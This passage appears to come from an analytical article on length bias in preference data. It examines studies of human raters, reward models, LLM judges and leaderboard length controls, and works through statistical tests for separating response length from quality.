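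In a separate test, Guo and colleagues asked people which answers they found more helpful, using about 30 questions from each of 12 subject collections. The testers did not consistently prefer longer answers. ChatGPT's answers to English medical questions were more than twice as long as the human ones, but testers found them more helpful only 23% of the time. The figure for Chinese medical questions was 30%. The researchers suggest that people may have wanted the direct answers that human experts gave. In the three collections where ChatGPT wrote less than people on average, testers preferred its answers 60% to 71% of the time. They also preferred its answers in six of the nine collections where it wrote more. The samples are small and the average lengths cover whole collections, but unlike the HC3 bars in the survey's chart, these results come from human judgments.

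### Clinicians who chose longer answers

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, an August 2026 clinical study, more than 700 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons of responses from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote which response. The winning responses were longer, and the researchers conclude that this "indicates a verbosity bias in pairwise preference". Elsewhere they are more cautious, describing their analyses as "mechanism probes rather than causal identification" and saying in the discussion only that the length result is consistent with an advantage for verbosity or presentation.

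The clinicians also scored each response separately, and they rarely chose one they had scored lower. They chose the response with the lower accuracy score in 2.1% of comparisons and the one with the lower harmlessness score in 4.0%. The accuracy scores differed in 63.1% of comparisons, and in about 97% of these the clinicians chose the response they had scored higher for accuracy. When the harmlessness scores differed, they chose the higher-scored response 93% of the time.

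These figures limit how much of the length pattern could come from clinicians choosing responses they considered less accurate. Reversing every such choice would lower the chosen-longer share by at most 2.1 percentage points, even if the longer response had won every time. The limit for harmlessness is 4.0 points.

But the scores don't show whether the clinicians were biased, because the study does not report mistakes separately for pairs where the longer response was more accurate and pairs where the shorter one was. The published totals are consistent with very different error asymmetries. If clinicians made mistakes at the same rate in both kinds of pairs, the asymmetry is zero. If all the mistakes favoured the longer response, the asymmetry depends on how often the shorter response was more accurate. If it was more accurate in half of the untied pairs, clinicians chose wrongly in about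 7% of those pairs, and the asymmetry is 7 points. If it was more accurate in only a tenth of the untied pairs, they chose wrongly in about 33% of them, and the asymmetry is 33 points.

In the other 36.9% of comparisons, the two responses tied on accuracy, so length could have influenced the choice more. But the scores don't show whether clinicians picked the longer response for its length or for its completeness.

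In the paper's comparison of surface features with safety, the safety scores also predict most of what the surface features predict. The researchers use a pseudo-R², which is 0 when a feature doesn't help predict the clinicians' choices and 1 when it predicts every choice with certainty. The two safety scores, accuracy and harmlessness, together reach 0.551, and the surface features reach 0.588. All the features together reach only 0.731, so adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the pseudo-R² by 0.18.

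### Four findings that researchers cite for one another

Papers on this subject tend to use "length bias" for several different results.

| Finding | What researchers measure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Skew in the data | How often, or by how much, chosen responses are longer | Texts and their labels |
| A reward model's correlation with length | Whether the model's scores rise with length | What that model learned |
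| An LLM judge's preference for length | Which response a language model picks | That judge |
| Rater error toward length | Whether people choose a longer response because of its length when it is worse | Those raters |

Only rater error involves people making mistakes. The other three can occur without it, and a reward model's scores can correlate strongly with length even when its training data is only slightly skewed toward longer responses.

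Suppose raters choose the longer response in 51% of pairs, and a reward model learns only to add a tiny bonus for each extra word. Its scores then have a correlation of exactly 1 with length, although it predicts that the longer response is barely more likely to win. The correlation depends largely on whether the model has learned anything besides length, so it doesn't measure how strongly the raters favoured length.

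The scores of the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT had a correlation of 0.72 with length, although raters preferred the longer response in only 55.7% of the pairs. Squaring the correlation suggests that length accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The model's scores matched the raters' choices on only 61.5% of new pairs, so it had learned little about their preferences beyond length.

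Their other results show that the correlation is a poor measure of what raters do. Stack had a larger skew than WebGPT, but the model trained on it had a lower correlation, 0.55. RLCD had no raters, and its model's correlation was 0.67. The researchers then trained another WebGPT model after adding artificial pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a good answer to a different one. The correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35, while agreement with the raters rose slightly, to 62.5%. The raters' behaviour cannot explain the drop in correlation, because the human labels were the same for both models.

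To find out why reward models rely on length, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the scores for each pair of responses during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, meaning that the model never learned to tell the two responses apart. When the model was confident, it usually favored the longer response, whether or not the rater had chosen it. The model may therefore have learned to favor length from a fairly small number of easy pairs in which the longer response was the chosen one, then applied that rule to all pairs.

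*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* also uses reward models as evidence for its account of where length bias begins. Of the concise, ordinary and detailed answers that GPT-4 wrote for the study, all ten reward models tested scored the detailed ones highest and the concise ones lowest. But people in the same study also preferred the detailed answers and disliked the concise ones, so the models' scores may reflect the information those people wanted.

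### Two citations traced to their sources

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) write that models and human annotators often prefer longer responses "even when content is held constant", citing two papers from 2023. This is a strong claim, because holding content constant would rule out the explanation that longer responses are better.

One such reading appears in a study of AI judges by Saito and colleagues. Its evidence about people is a plot showing that the HH-RLHF raters tended to choose longer responses. This is a skew in the data, measured without holding content constant. The researchers say they deliberately avoided the usual method of lengthening a text while keeping its content the same. They describe an earlier experiment that did use this method, but it also tested AI judges. It repeated items in answers to requests such as naming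 round fruits, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 favored the repetitive answers more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 10% for GPT-4.

The other citation is to Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained a reward model on the HH data, had it score 4,000 responses, and found that longer responses tended to get higher scores. This result describes the reward model, but when they discuss where the correlation might come from, they mention that annotators may be inclined to favour longer sentences, "which is expected". They offer the human preference as a plausible assumption, but a later paper cites them as having demonstrated it.

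Human raters may still be biased toward length. Most of Kim and colleagues' argument is about reward models and doesn't depend on that claim. Their method of editing length and content separately is also much closer to a proper test of it than the methods in either of the papers they cite.

*Preferred, Not Safer* contains a milder example. It cites three papers to show that preference-based systems can pick up biases toward features such as verbosity. One of these, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied human annotators. The other two are about language models as evaluators, and one of those is about whether models favour their own writing. So only one of the three papers is relevant to whether clinicians, or people in general, have such biases.

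### Why the cause matters for the remedy

A developer might reply that the source of the problem matters little in practice. If a reward model relies on length, the assistant trained with it will learn to write more, and users will have to read the longer responses whether the problem began with raters, sampling or the model.

A reward model that barely improves on counting words is a practical problem even if every rater was unbiased. Singhal and colleagues compared the rewards of responses of similar length before and after training on WebGPT. The assistant's reward rose by 0.82 overall, but nearly all of the gain came from writing longer responses, and only 2% of it remained within groups of similar length. They also trained an assistant without a learned reward model, rewarding it only for getting close to a target length. AI judges preferred its responses to the original model's 56%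 of the time, compared with 58% for the assistant trained in the usual way.

But knowing that there is a problem doesn't tell the developer what to change.

| Source of the length pattern | A change that could help | What could go wrong with a length penalty instead |
|---|---|---|
| Raters miss errors in long responses | Better instructions, more time, or separate checks of each claim | The assistant writes less, but the labels still reward errors |
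| Stronger models wrote longer responses | Pair responses from the same model | The reward model keeps learning to recognize a model's style |
| Longer responses were better | Keep the labels and test for padding separately | The assistant leaves out things that users need |
| The reward model exaggerated a small skew | Change its training or add pairs that teach it about content | The assistant finds another shortcut |

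Retraining raters costs money and can make the labels less accurate if the raters were right. Raters who learn to distrust long responses may begin to reject complete answers in favour of short ones that leave something out, even though the labels would look more balanced.

Removing the skew from the data has a similar risk. When Singhal and colleagues dropped WebGPT pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, the reward model's correlation with length disappeared, but its agreement with the raters fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Always picking the longer response would have agreed with them more often. The model lost useful information if length was a sign of quality, but if the raters were biased, some of the lost agreement was agreement with their mistakes. The same treatment worked much better on Stack, where the trained assistant wrote shorter responses that AI judges preferred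 to those from standard training. On RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length hardly changed.

Mistaking a reward model's bias for a rater's can also add errors to the data. Kim and colleagues rewrite responses at different lengths while trying to keep their meaning, and flag a pair when the rewriting reverses the reward model's preference more than half the time. They then shorten the preferred response to the length of the other and label the other as better. Suppose a rater chose a 200-word response because it gave the correct dose of a drug, while the 80-word alternative gave a dangerous one. If the reward model had preferred the correct response only for its length, it might reverse its preference once both responses had 80 words. The new label would then mark the dangerous dose as better, even though the rater had a good reason for the original choice. The method also adds pairs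 that teach the model to prefer better content at equal length, and Kim and colleagues report that it reduces length bias overall. But a reversal by the reward model is not evidence about why the rater chose a response.

Length penalties can also have side effects that are hard to notice. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty that grew with every token:

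adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

The experiments used length penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8. With λ at 4, a response that is 100 tokens longer needs 4 more points of reward to break even. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its scores on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. The model could no longer increase its reward by writing more, and it seems to have increased it by sounding more confident.

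A developer who checks only the length of responses could count a correction as a success when the bias has moved to another trait. Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses cannot distinguish this from a real improvement, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on such corrections reported enough evidence to rule out a moved bias. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different assistants, or to select among new responses from them, and then checking whether correctness, confidence and flattery have changed along with length.

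## Controls that use labels already collected

Analysts with a finished preference dataset often control for length. They compare responses of similar length, or add length to a regression, and see what else predicts the raters' choices. This helps with ranking models, but it doesn't show whether the raters are biased. Testing for bias requires holding quality fixed and seeing whether length still predicts the choice.

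Two of the invented groups of raters from earlier each chose the longer response in 60% of pairs and the better response in 75%, but only one group was biased toward length.

| | Unbiased raters | Biased raters |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer response when it is better | 75% | 85% |
| Choose the longer response when it is worse | 25% | 35% |
| Effect of quality, with length held fixed | 50 points | 50 points |
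| Effect of length, with quality held fixed (error asymmetry) | 0 points | 20 points |

An analyst can hold length fixed by comparing how often raters choose the longer response when it is better and when it is worse. The biased and unbiased raters are both 50 percentage points more likely to choose it when it is better, so this comparison doesn't distinguish them. The analyst can instead hold quality fixed by comparing how often raters choose the better response when it is longer and when it is shorter. The unbiased raters choose it 75% of the time in both cases, while the biased raters choose it 85% of the time when it is longer and 65% when it is shorter.

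Controlling for length takes much less work than controlling for quality, because a program can count words in seconds, while someone has to read the responses to judge how good they are.

### Ratings of the same prompt in PRISM

PRISM is a public dataset from late 2023 in which people chatted with AI models and rated the responses. Chen and colleagues reanalysed 29,347 of these ratings, from 1,396 participants, in October 2026. At the start of each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the same prompt, and the participant who had written the prompt rated each answer from 1 to 100. The regression was:

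s = α + Σ βₖxₖ + μ + π + ε

Here s is the rating of one response. Each conversation has its own baseline α, which absorbs the effects of the prompt and the participant. Each xₖ is one of twelve features of the text, such as its length, and βₖ is the weight on that feature. μ and π adjust for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen, and ε is the residual.

Length had the largest weight of the twelve features. With the other features equal, a response that was one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation got 5.56 more points. The best and worst ratings in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. Length means the logarithm of the word count, so going from 50 words to 100 counts as much as going from 200 to 400.

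The regression controls for many things, but not for quality. Chen and colleagues designed seven of the features to match qualities such as helpfulness and safety, but most of these features were barely related to how participants perceived those qualities. For example, a response's similarity to the prompt had almost no link with how helpful participants found it. None of the twelve features measures whether a response is correct. The 5.56 points can therefore include quality, a preference for detail and length bias in any proportion.

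Even a fairly good measure of quality can leave much of the merit in the length weight. Suppose that participants ignore length and give 10 more points for each standard deviation of quality, and that length has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. The weight on length then depends on how well the analyst's measure tracks true quality:

| Correlation between the measure and true quality | Weight on length |
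|---|---|
| No measure in the regression | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 |

### Two samples from the same model

Later in each conversation, participants rated pairs of responses from a single model, and the weight on length was 1.84. Because both responses came from the same model, this result can't be due to better models writing longer responses. But the longer response in a pair may still be more complete.

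Differences between models may not account for the two-thirds drop in the length weight, from 5.56 to 1.84. The original regression had already adjusted for each model's average rating, and the two weights may be on different scales. Chen and colleagues divide each feature by its standard deviation within conversations, pooled over all responses, and don't describe a separate scaling for the later turns. Two responses from one model probably differ less in length than responses from four models. If the standard deviation of log length were 0.6 at the start of conversations and 0.2 later, and the analysis used each figure for its own turns, a constant effect of 9.27 points per unit of log length would appear as 5.56 at the start and 1.85 later.

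If both weights use the same scale, the effect of length shrank, but so did the effects of other features. The weight on relevance to the prompt fell from 3.69 to 1.12, a slightly larger proportional drop than that of the length weight. Participants may have given closer ratings to two responses that were much alike, which would shrink every weight. The drop in the length weight therefore doesn't show what share of the length effect was confounding.

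### Signs of taste in the PRISM ratings

When Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, a one-standard-deviation increase in participants' requests for shorter rather than longer answers lowered the weight they gave length by 0.68 points. This fits a difference in taste better than an error in judging quality. If people rewarded length only because they mistook it for quality, those who say they want less text would have no obvious reason to reward it less. However, they could also be more careful readers who notice padding. Requests made in the same conversation had no detectable link with the weight on length, which is hard to explain on either account.

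The weight was also higher for longer prompts and for conversations about controversial topics, where a good answer may need to cover more. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants would prefer the shorter response when the other features are equal.

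In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two responses, and randomly assigned new participants to read the responses or hear them in a synthetic voice. Both groups rated longer responses higher, but the slope was 4.92 for readers and 3.52 for listeners. Both groups judged the same words, so the merit of longer responses can't explain the difference between the slopes. That difference is only just statistically significant, with a 95% interval that starts at 0.03.

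If the difference is real, whether people read or hear a response affects how much they reward its length. But the difference doesn't show which group was wrong. Readers can see at a glance that a response is long and might reward it for that. Listeners might miss details that deserved credit, or might reasonably find a long spoken answer tedious. When explaining their choices, readers used the word "detail" more, and listeners used "user" and "help" more.

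### Style control on Arena

Leaderboards based on human votes control for length in order to rank models. On Arena, the adjustment is known as style control. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site, added length to the Bradley–Terry formula, along with counts of headings and lists. Leaving those counts out, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ × length difference)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the strengths of the two models, and γ is the change in the log-odds of winning for each unit of extra length. The leaderboard ranks models by strength, which estimates how they would do if their answers were equally long. Because each model has its own strength, a tendency for stronger models to write more doesn't inflate γ, as it could inflate a slope fitted to length alone.

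But γ can be large even when length influences no voter. Suppose that model B always writes 200 words. Half of model A's answers are complete, run to 300 words and win 70% of their votes. The other half are incomplete, run to 100 words and win 40%. Voters care only about completeness, so they have no length bias. The formula still gives a γ of 0.63 per 100 words, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 65%.

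The adjustment can then remove merit from another model's score. Suppose that model C always writes 100 words more than B because it includes a step that users need, and that it wins 65% of its votes against B. The formula attributes those wins to length and rates the two models as equally strong. This is a mistake if the goal is to find out which model gives better answers, but it may be acceptable if the goal is to stop developers from climbing the leaderboard by padding.

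LMSYS calls length a confounder but adds that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) calls it a mediator, meaning a step through which one thing affects another. "Mediator" describes length in Arena better, because a model determines the length of its answers, which may then affect the vote. Controlling for a mediator removes any part of the model's advantage that varies with length, whether it comes from useful detail or padding.

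AlpacaEval is a leaderboard with an LLM judge, and its length control estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. This adjustment raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge had rewarded length more than Arena's voters did. The higher correlation does not show whether the voters rewarded length too much, because their votes were the standard for the comparison.

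Other adjustments on vote-based leaderboards have similar limits. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes one that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time isn't part of the answer, so controlling for it is less likely to hide real differences in quality. When Arena introduced *sentiment control*, which adjusts for how positive an answer sounds, it warned that the analysis was still observational and that positive answers might also be better ones. Adjustments for length need the same caution, because longer answers might also be better.

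### Balancing the pairs by length

An analyst can also drop some pairs to balance the data by length, instead of adding length to a formula. Singhal and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier. They grouped pairs by length difference, in steps of 10 tokens. If, for example, pairs with a chosen response about 20 tokens longer outnumbered pairs with one about 20 tokens shorter, they randomly dropped the surplus. Reward models trained on the remaining pairs agreed with the labels on test pairs less often than models trained on all the pairs.

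| Dataset | Agreement before balancing | Agreement after balancing | Smallest possible share of pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 19% |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 26% |

The last column is calculated from how often the chosen response was longer. In WebGPT, it was longer in 55.7% of pairs and shorter in 44.3%, so balancing has to remove at least the difference, 11.4% of the pairs.

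Agreement may have dropped because the models lost a useful sign of quality or because they stopped reproducing some of the raters' mistakes. The models also had fewer pairs to learn from, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because RLCD lost the largest share of its pairs and its agreement fell the least.

The drop also can't be a measure of rater bias, because RLCD had no raters and agreement still fell by seven points.

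Balancing can also make the labels less accurate. In 1,000 pairs from each of the two groups of raters at the start of this section, the longer response won 600 times, so balancing drops 200 of those 600 pairs. With the unbiased raters, about 175 of the dropped labels were correct, and the accuracy of the remaining labels falls from 75% to 72%. With the biased raters, about 142 were correct, and accuracy rises from 75% to 76%. An analyst who doesn't know which responses were better can't tell whether balancing helped.

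### Testing for error asymmetry

The best test of existing labels needs quality judgments that don't depend on the raters. An analyst would:

1. Draw a random sample of pairs, before any filtering based on the raters' choices.
2. Have experts who haven't seen those choices decide which response is better under a stated standard, and by how much. For questions with checkable answers, a program can do this.
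3. Separate the pairs in which the better response is longer from those in which it is shorter.
4. Match the two groups on the size of the quality gap, then compare the raters' accuracy.

Matching guards against the problem described earlier, in which unequal difficulty creates an error asymmetry without length bias. In this invented example, raters ignore length but find large gaps easier to see:

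| Quality gap | Right when the better response is longer | Right when the better response is shorter | Accuracy in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 of 100 | 108 of 180 | 60% |
| Medium | 150 of 200 | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| Large | 360 of 400 | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| All pairs | 570 of 700 (81%) | 204 of 300 (68%) | |

The error asymmetry in the totals is 13 points, but only because most pairs whose better response is longer have large gaps, while most of the other pairs have small ones. If the analyst takes 100 pairs with small gaps, 80 with medium gaps and 40 with large gaps from each group, accuracy is 71% in both.

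Matching also leaves fewer pairs. With 220 in each group, the estimated asymmetry has a margin of error of about 8.5 points. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 1,750 pairs per group. If the shorter response is better in only 30% of pairs, the experts would have to judge nearly 6,000 pairs to find 1,750 such pairs.

An analyst can use every pair by fitting a curve instead:

P(longer response chosen) = σ(a + b × g)

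Here g is the quality of the longer response minus the quality of the shorter one, b is how strongly raters respond to quality, and a is how strongly they favor the longer response when the two are equally good. For equally good responses, raters choose the longer one half the time if a is 0 and 55% of the time if a is 0.2.

Both versions assume that gaps of the same size are equally easy to notice, which may not be true. An expert might consider a missing step and a wrong number equally serious. A rater can spot the missing step by comparing the two responses, but may have to look something up to catch the wrong number. The analyst should therefore also match pairs on the type of flaw.

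Mistakes by the experts can also create an asymmetry. Suppose that the longer response is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs, that raters are right 80% of the time regardless of length, and that experts are right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The experts will label the longer response better in 660 pairs, 30 of them wrongly, and the shorter response better in 340 pairs, 70 of them wrongly. The raters will therefore agree with the experts in 77% of the first set and 68% of the second, an asymmetry of almost 10 points without any length bias. Taking equal numbers of pairs from each set wouldn't help, because the shares of mislabelled pairs would stay the same. The analyst needs more accurate labels, for example from several experts per pair, or an estimate of how often the experts are wrong.

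### Who has run this test

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measured error asymmetry in AI judges that compare answers to questions about images. GPT-4o was 32.9 points more accurate when the better answer was longer than when it was shorter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.9 points more accurate. The study did not match the two groups on the size of the quality gap, so unequal difficulty may account for some of the difference.

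The study also found a larger asymmetry when it grouped the pairs by which answer was more informative instead of which was longer. For GPT-4o, this asymmetry was 59.0 points, and it was still 44.6 points after the researchers padded the shorter answers to match the longer ones in length. An asymmetry by length can therefore partly reflect a judge's preference for detail, and the same could be true of human raters.

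*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve AI judges with human annotators in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and the humans in 60.2%. In judgments of overall quality, the gap grew to 9.1 percentage points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. The gap measures how much more often the judges favour length than people do, so any bias they share cancels out. Mikhailov and colleagues also point out that length and content vary together, so the figures don't isolate an effect of wordiness.

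Neither study applies the test to raters, because both use human choices as the standard. *Style Over Substance* comes closer to such a test, because its researchers deliberately put flaws into the answers and so knew about them before anyone judged. The attorney experiment described earlier also used drafts of known quality.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* also produced some of the data needed to test raters for length bias. The researchers found many mistakes in the human labels and corrected them by hand before testing the judges. One example asked which way to push a red car to bring it closer to an American flag. Both answers said left, but the annotator chose the longer one, which contradicted itself by also saying that the flag was to the right of the car. One case does not prove that raters favor length. The researchers could test for this by comparing how often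 annotators were wrong when the better answer was longer and when it was shorter, but they do not report the corrections that way.

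## Experiments that change length

Comparing raters' existing choices with expert judgments takes a lot of work, and the longer and shorter responses may still differ in ways that nobody measured. An experimenter can instead change a response's length and see whether raters' choices change.

The experimenter randomly shows each rater either the long or the short version of a response. The prompts, the rival responses and the raters' tastes are then the same on average in both groups, even in ways the experimenter never considered.

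Random assignment can't make the two versions identical in everything except length. Cutting a response from 200 words to 100 means dropping an example or packing the same points into denser sentences. Padding keeps the points but makes them harder to find. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* mentions sampling several responses of different lengths from a model instead, but it is then hard to ensure that they are equally good.

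### Legal drafts with the lengths reversed

The attorney study by Yang and colleagues included an experiment of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the excellent, good and intermediate drafts for 30 legal tasks. Its instructions described six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance, but not length. The excellent drafts were still about twice as long as the intermediate ones.

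Twelve of the attorneys returned for the 300 comparisons in which a longer draft replaced the weaker one. The excellent draft in each pair stayed the same. The same model wrote the replacement under the same quality instructions, with a target length:

target = 2 × (words in the excellent draft) − (words in the original weaker draft)

If the excellent draft had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the weaker draft was 2,000 words, which took it from 500 words shorter than the excellent draft to about 500 words longer. The researchers accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent draft.

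| Excellent draft compared with | Pairs | Excellent draft won before | Excellent draft won after | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate draft | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good draft | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Either | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

To estimate how much of the excellent draft's original advantage went with length, Yang and colleagues used a simple model. L is the advantage of being the longer draft, and Q is the advantage from everything else:

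before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points. Q is their average minus 50, or 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage. The 95% intervals are wide, from 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and from 0.7 to 13.2 for Q. They also don't allow for similarities between judgments of the same task.

The model assumes that apart from its length, the new weaker draft is exactly as good as the old one. That may be wrong, because a draft with twice as many words has room for more analysis. Let c be the number of points by which the new draft's content lowers the excellent draft's win rate, so that the second equation becomes:

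after = 50 + Q − L − c

There are now three unknowns and two equations, and these combinations all fit the results:

| Effect of the new draft's content (c) | Advantage of length (L) | Other advantage (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 26.7 | 0 | 20.3 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| 0 | 13.3 | 7.0 |
| −5 | 15.8 | 4.5 |

In the first row, the attorneys ignore length and choose the longer draft because its extra analysis makes it better. In the last row, having to reach a word count makes the new draft worse, so the attorneys favour length even more than the original model suggests. Yang and colleagues therefore do not treat the whole effect as bias. Even L can include a reasonable wish for fuller legal analysis.

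### Other clues from the attorneys

If attorneys gave credit for every extra word, the longer draft should win more often as the gap grows. In the original comparisons, it didn't do so consistently:

| Gap between the drafts | Attorneys chose the higher-quality draft |
|---|---|
| 3–337 words | 64.0% |
| 337–595 words | 67.1% |
| 596–961 words | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 words | 65.7% |

A regression also showed no clear link between the size of the gap in words and the choice (p = 0.206). Yang and colleagues suggest that attorneys may respond more to which draft is longer than to how much longer it is. But each percentage in the table has a margin of error of nearly five points, so a modest trend could easily have gone undetected. The gap in words may also be the wrong measure, since 400 extra words matter more in a short email than in a long memo.

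The attorneys worked quickly, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. Each compared the same three drafts in three different pairs, so they may have done most of the reading during the first comparison. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attorneys may have been fast partly because they took shortcuts, such as favouring the longer draft.

Attorneys also scored drafts against detailed rubrics. The higher-quality draft scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 66.9% when attorneys compared drafts directly. Since the higher-quality draft was nearly always longer, the attorneys rewarded longer drafts much less when they used rubrics. The rubrics may have kept them from favouring length, or may not have captured the analysis that made the longer drafts better.

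### What a same-length draft would have added

More than the length of the weaker draft changed between the attorneys' first and second judgments. The model had written the new draft to meet a word count, and the attorneys had already judged the excellent draft. To measure the effect of these changes, the researchers could have regenerated some of the weaker drafts at their original length and put them through the same procedure.

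If the excellent draft had won 62% of the time against these same-length drafts, about 8 points of the 26.7-point drop would have come from regenerating and rejudging, and the other 18 from making the weaker draft longer. Without this comparison, the two effects can't be separated. For example, less careful second judgments could have pulled the win rate toward 50%. They could not have pushed it below 50% by themselves, but with only twelve attorneys, the observed 43.7% may be below 50% by chance.

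The researchers could also have tested their model directly by regenerating weaker drafts to match the length of the excellent ones. The model predicts that the excellent draft would then win 57% of the time.

Neither addition would show whether the attorneys were rewarding length or analysis. To find out, people would have to list what the longer drafts added, or test a padded version with no new content.

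### Rewriting a response and rewriting it back

Language models can lengthen or shorten a response in seconds, but they tend to change other things as well, such as correcting typos. Reber and colleagues developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to remove the influence of these side effects. To measure how length affects a reward model's scores, the method works like this:

1. Take a response and classify it as long or short.
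2. Ask a language model to change it to the other length and leave everything else alone.
3. Ask the model to change the rewritten response back to the original length.
4. Compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the score of the original.

If R is the reward model's score and y is the original response, the estimated effect of length is:

for a short response: R(longer(y)) − R(shorter(longer(y)))

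for a long response: R(longer(shorter(y))) − R(shorter(y))

Averaging these differences over all the responses gives the average effect of length. The language model has rewritten both versions in each comparison, so if it always corrects typos, neither version has any.

One published example, a short, carelessly typed answer about the history of first-person shooter games, scored 0.117. The longer rewrite scored 0.155, and when the language model shortened that rewrite, the score fell only to 0.147. About four fifths of the gain remained without the extra length, so that part probably came from tidier writing.

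Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples of length rewrites. Between the original and its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight. Between the two rewrites, the longer version scores higher in only five, and the average advantage is about a ninth as large. Eight examples are too few to measure an effect, but they show how much the side effects of rewriting can matter.

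RATE rests on two assumptions:

- The side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The language model must be as likely to correct typos when it shortens a response as when it lengthens one.
- The side effects add the same amount to the score whatever the length. A typo must cost as much in a short response as in a long one.

Reber and colleagues prove that if both hold, the estimate is correct on average and becomes more precise as the number of responses grows.

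The first assumption is harder to accept for length than for an attribute such as tone. A language model may add an example when it lengthens a response and drop a caveat when it shortens one. Corrected typos appear in both rewrites and cancel out, but an added example may appear only in the longer one. RATE may therefore measure the combined effect of length and the information that usually comes with it.

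To check RATE, the researchers applied it to a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, for which length should hardly matter. They selected reviews so that the positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. The apparent effect of length grew in a simple comparison of long and short reviews, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues then tested several leading reward models and found that comparing the average scores of long and short responses gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. They conclude that much of the apparent length bias in reward models may come from this simple comparison, which has the same weakness as the chosen-longer share. The comparison also overstated the improvement in one reward model designed to reduce length bias.

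These results concern reward models, not raters. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, and its earlier scores don't affect later ones. A person who sees both rewrites may recognize the text, so different raters would have to judge the two versions. An experimenter could replace R with the share of raters who choose each version over the same rival response. That share must stay between 0% and 100%, so the second assumption would fail if the rival were much better or worse. The experimenter would also need to check whether the longer rewrite contains new information.

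### People who preferred the shorter version

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed people RATE-style rewrites. GPT-4o answered 100 short questions from Arena, lengthened each answer, and then shortened the longer version. For each question, three online participants compared the two rewrites and could declare a tie.

People favoured the longer version 33.7% of the time, which matches 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority. The study's four reward models scored it higher in 60.1% of pairs on average. So reward models can score longer text higher even where people prefer the shorter version.

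Raters often disagreed on individual pairs. The reported agreement rate implies that only about 14 of the 89 majorities were unanimous, fewer than the 22 expected from coin tosses, although the tie option makes unanimity harder to reach. Majority voting can also make a mild preference look stronger. Leaving ties aside, if each rater independently chose the longer version 39% of the time, the majority would choose it in about 34% of pairs.

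The longer versions may also have been worse in ways other than length. In the paper's example, the short answer is a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer one adds some details, such as exercising for 30 minutes a day, but also calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification". Someone could have chosen the shorter answer to avoid the stiff wording.

The participants also had to justify each choice in writing, and the researchers warned that they would reject careless work. These conditions may have made the participants read more closely than people usually do when they label preference data. The results count against the idea that people always prefer longer text, but they don't show how rushed raters behave.

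### Padding that raised scores

In another experiment with human raters, padding did raise scores. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, studied how researchers judge peer reviews of conference papers. They picked one review for each of ten papers and padded it by hand, repeating its summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract, and writing out answers the reviewer had already given to multiple-choice questions. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755.

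The 458 evaluators were reviewers or senior reviewers at the conference, and each saw one version at random. They didn't know the experiment was about length. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73. If one padded score and one original score for the same review were picked at random, the padded score had a 64% chance of being higher, counting ties as half (95% interval: 60% to 69%).

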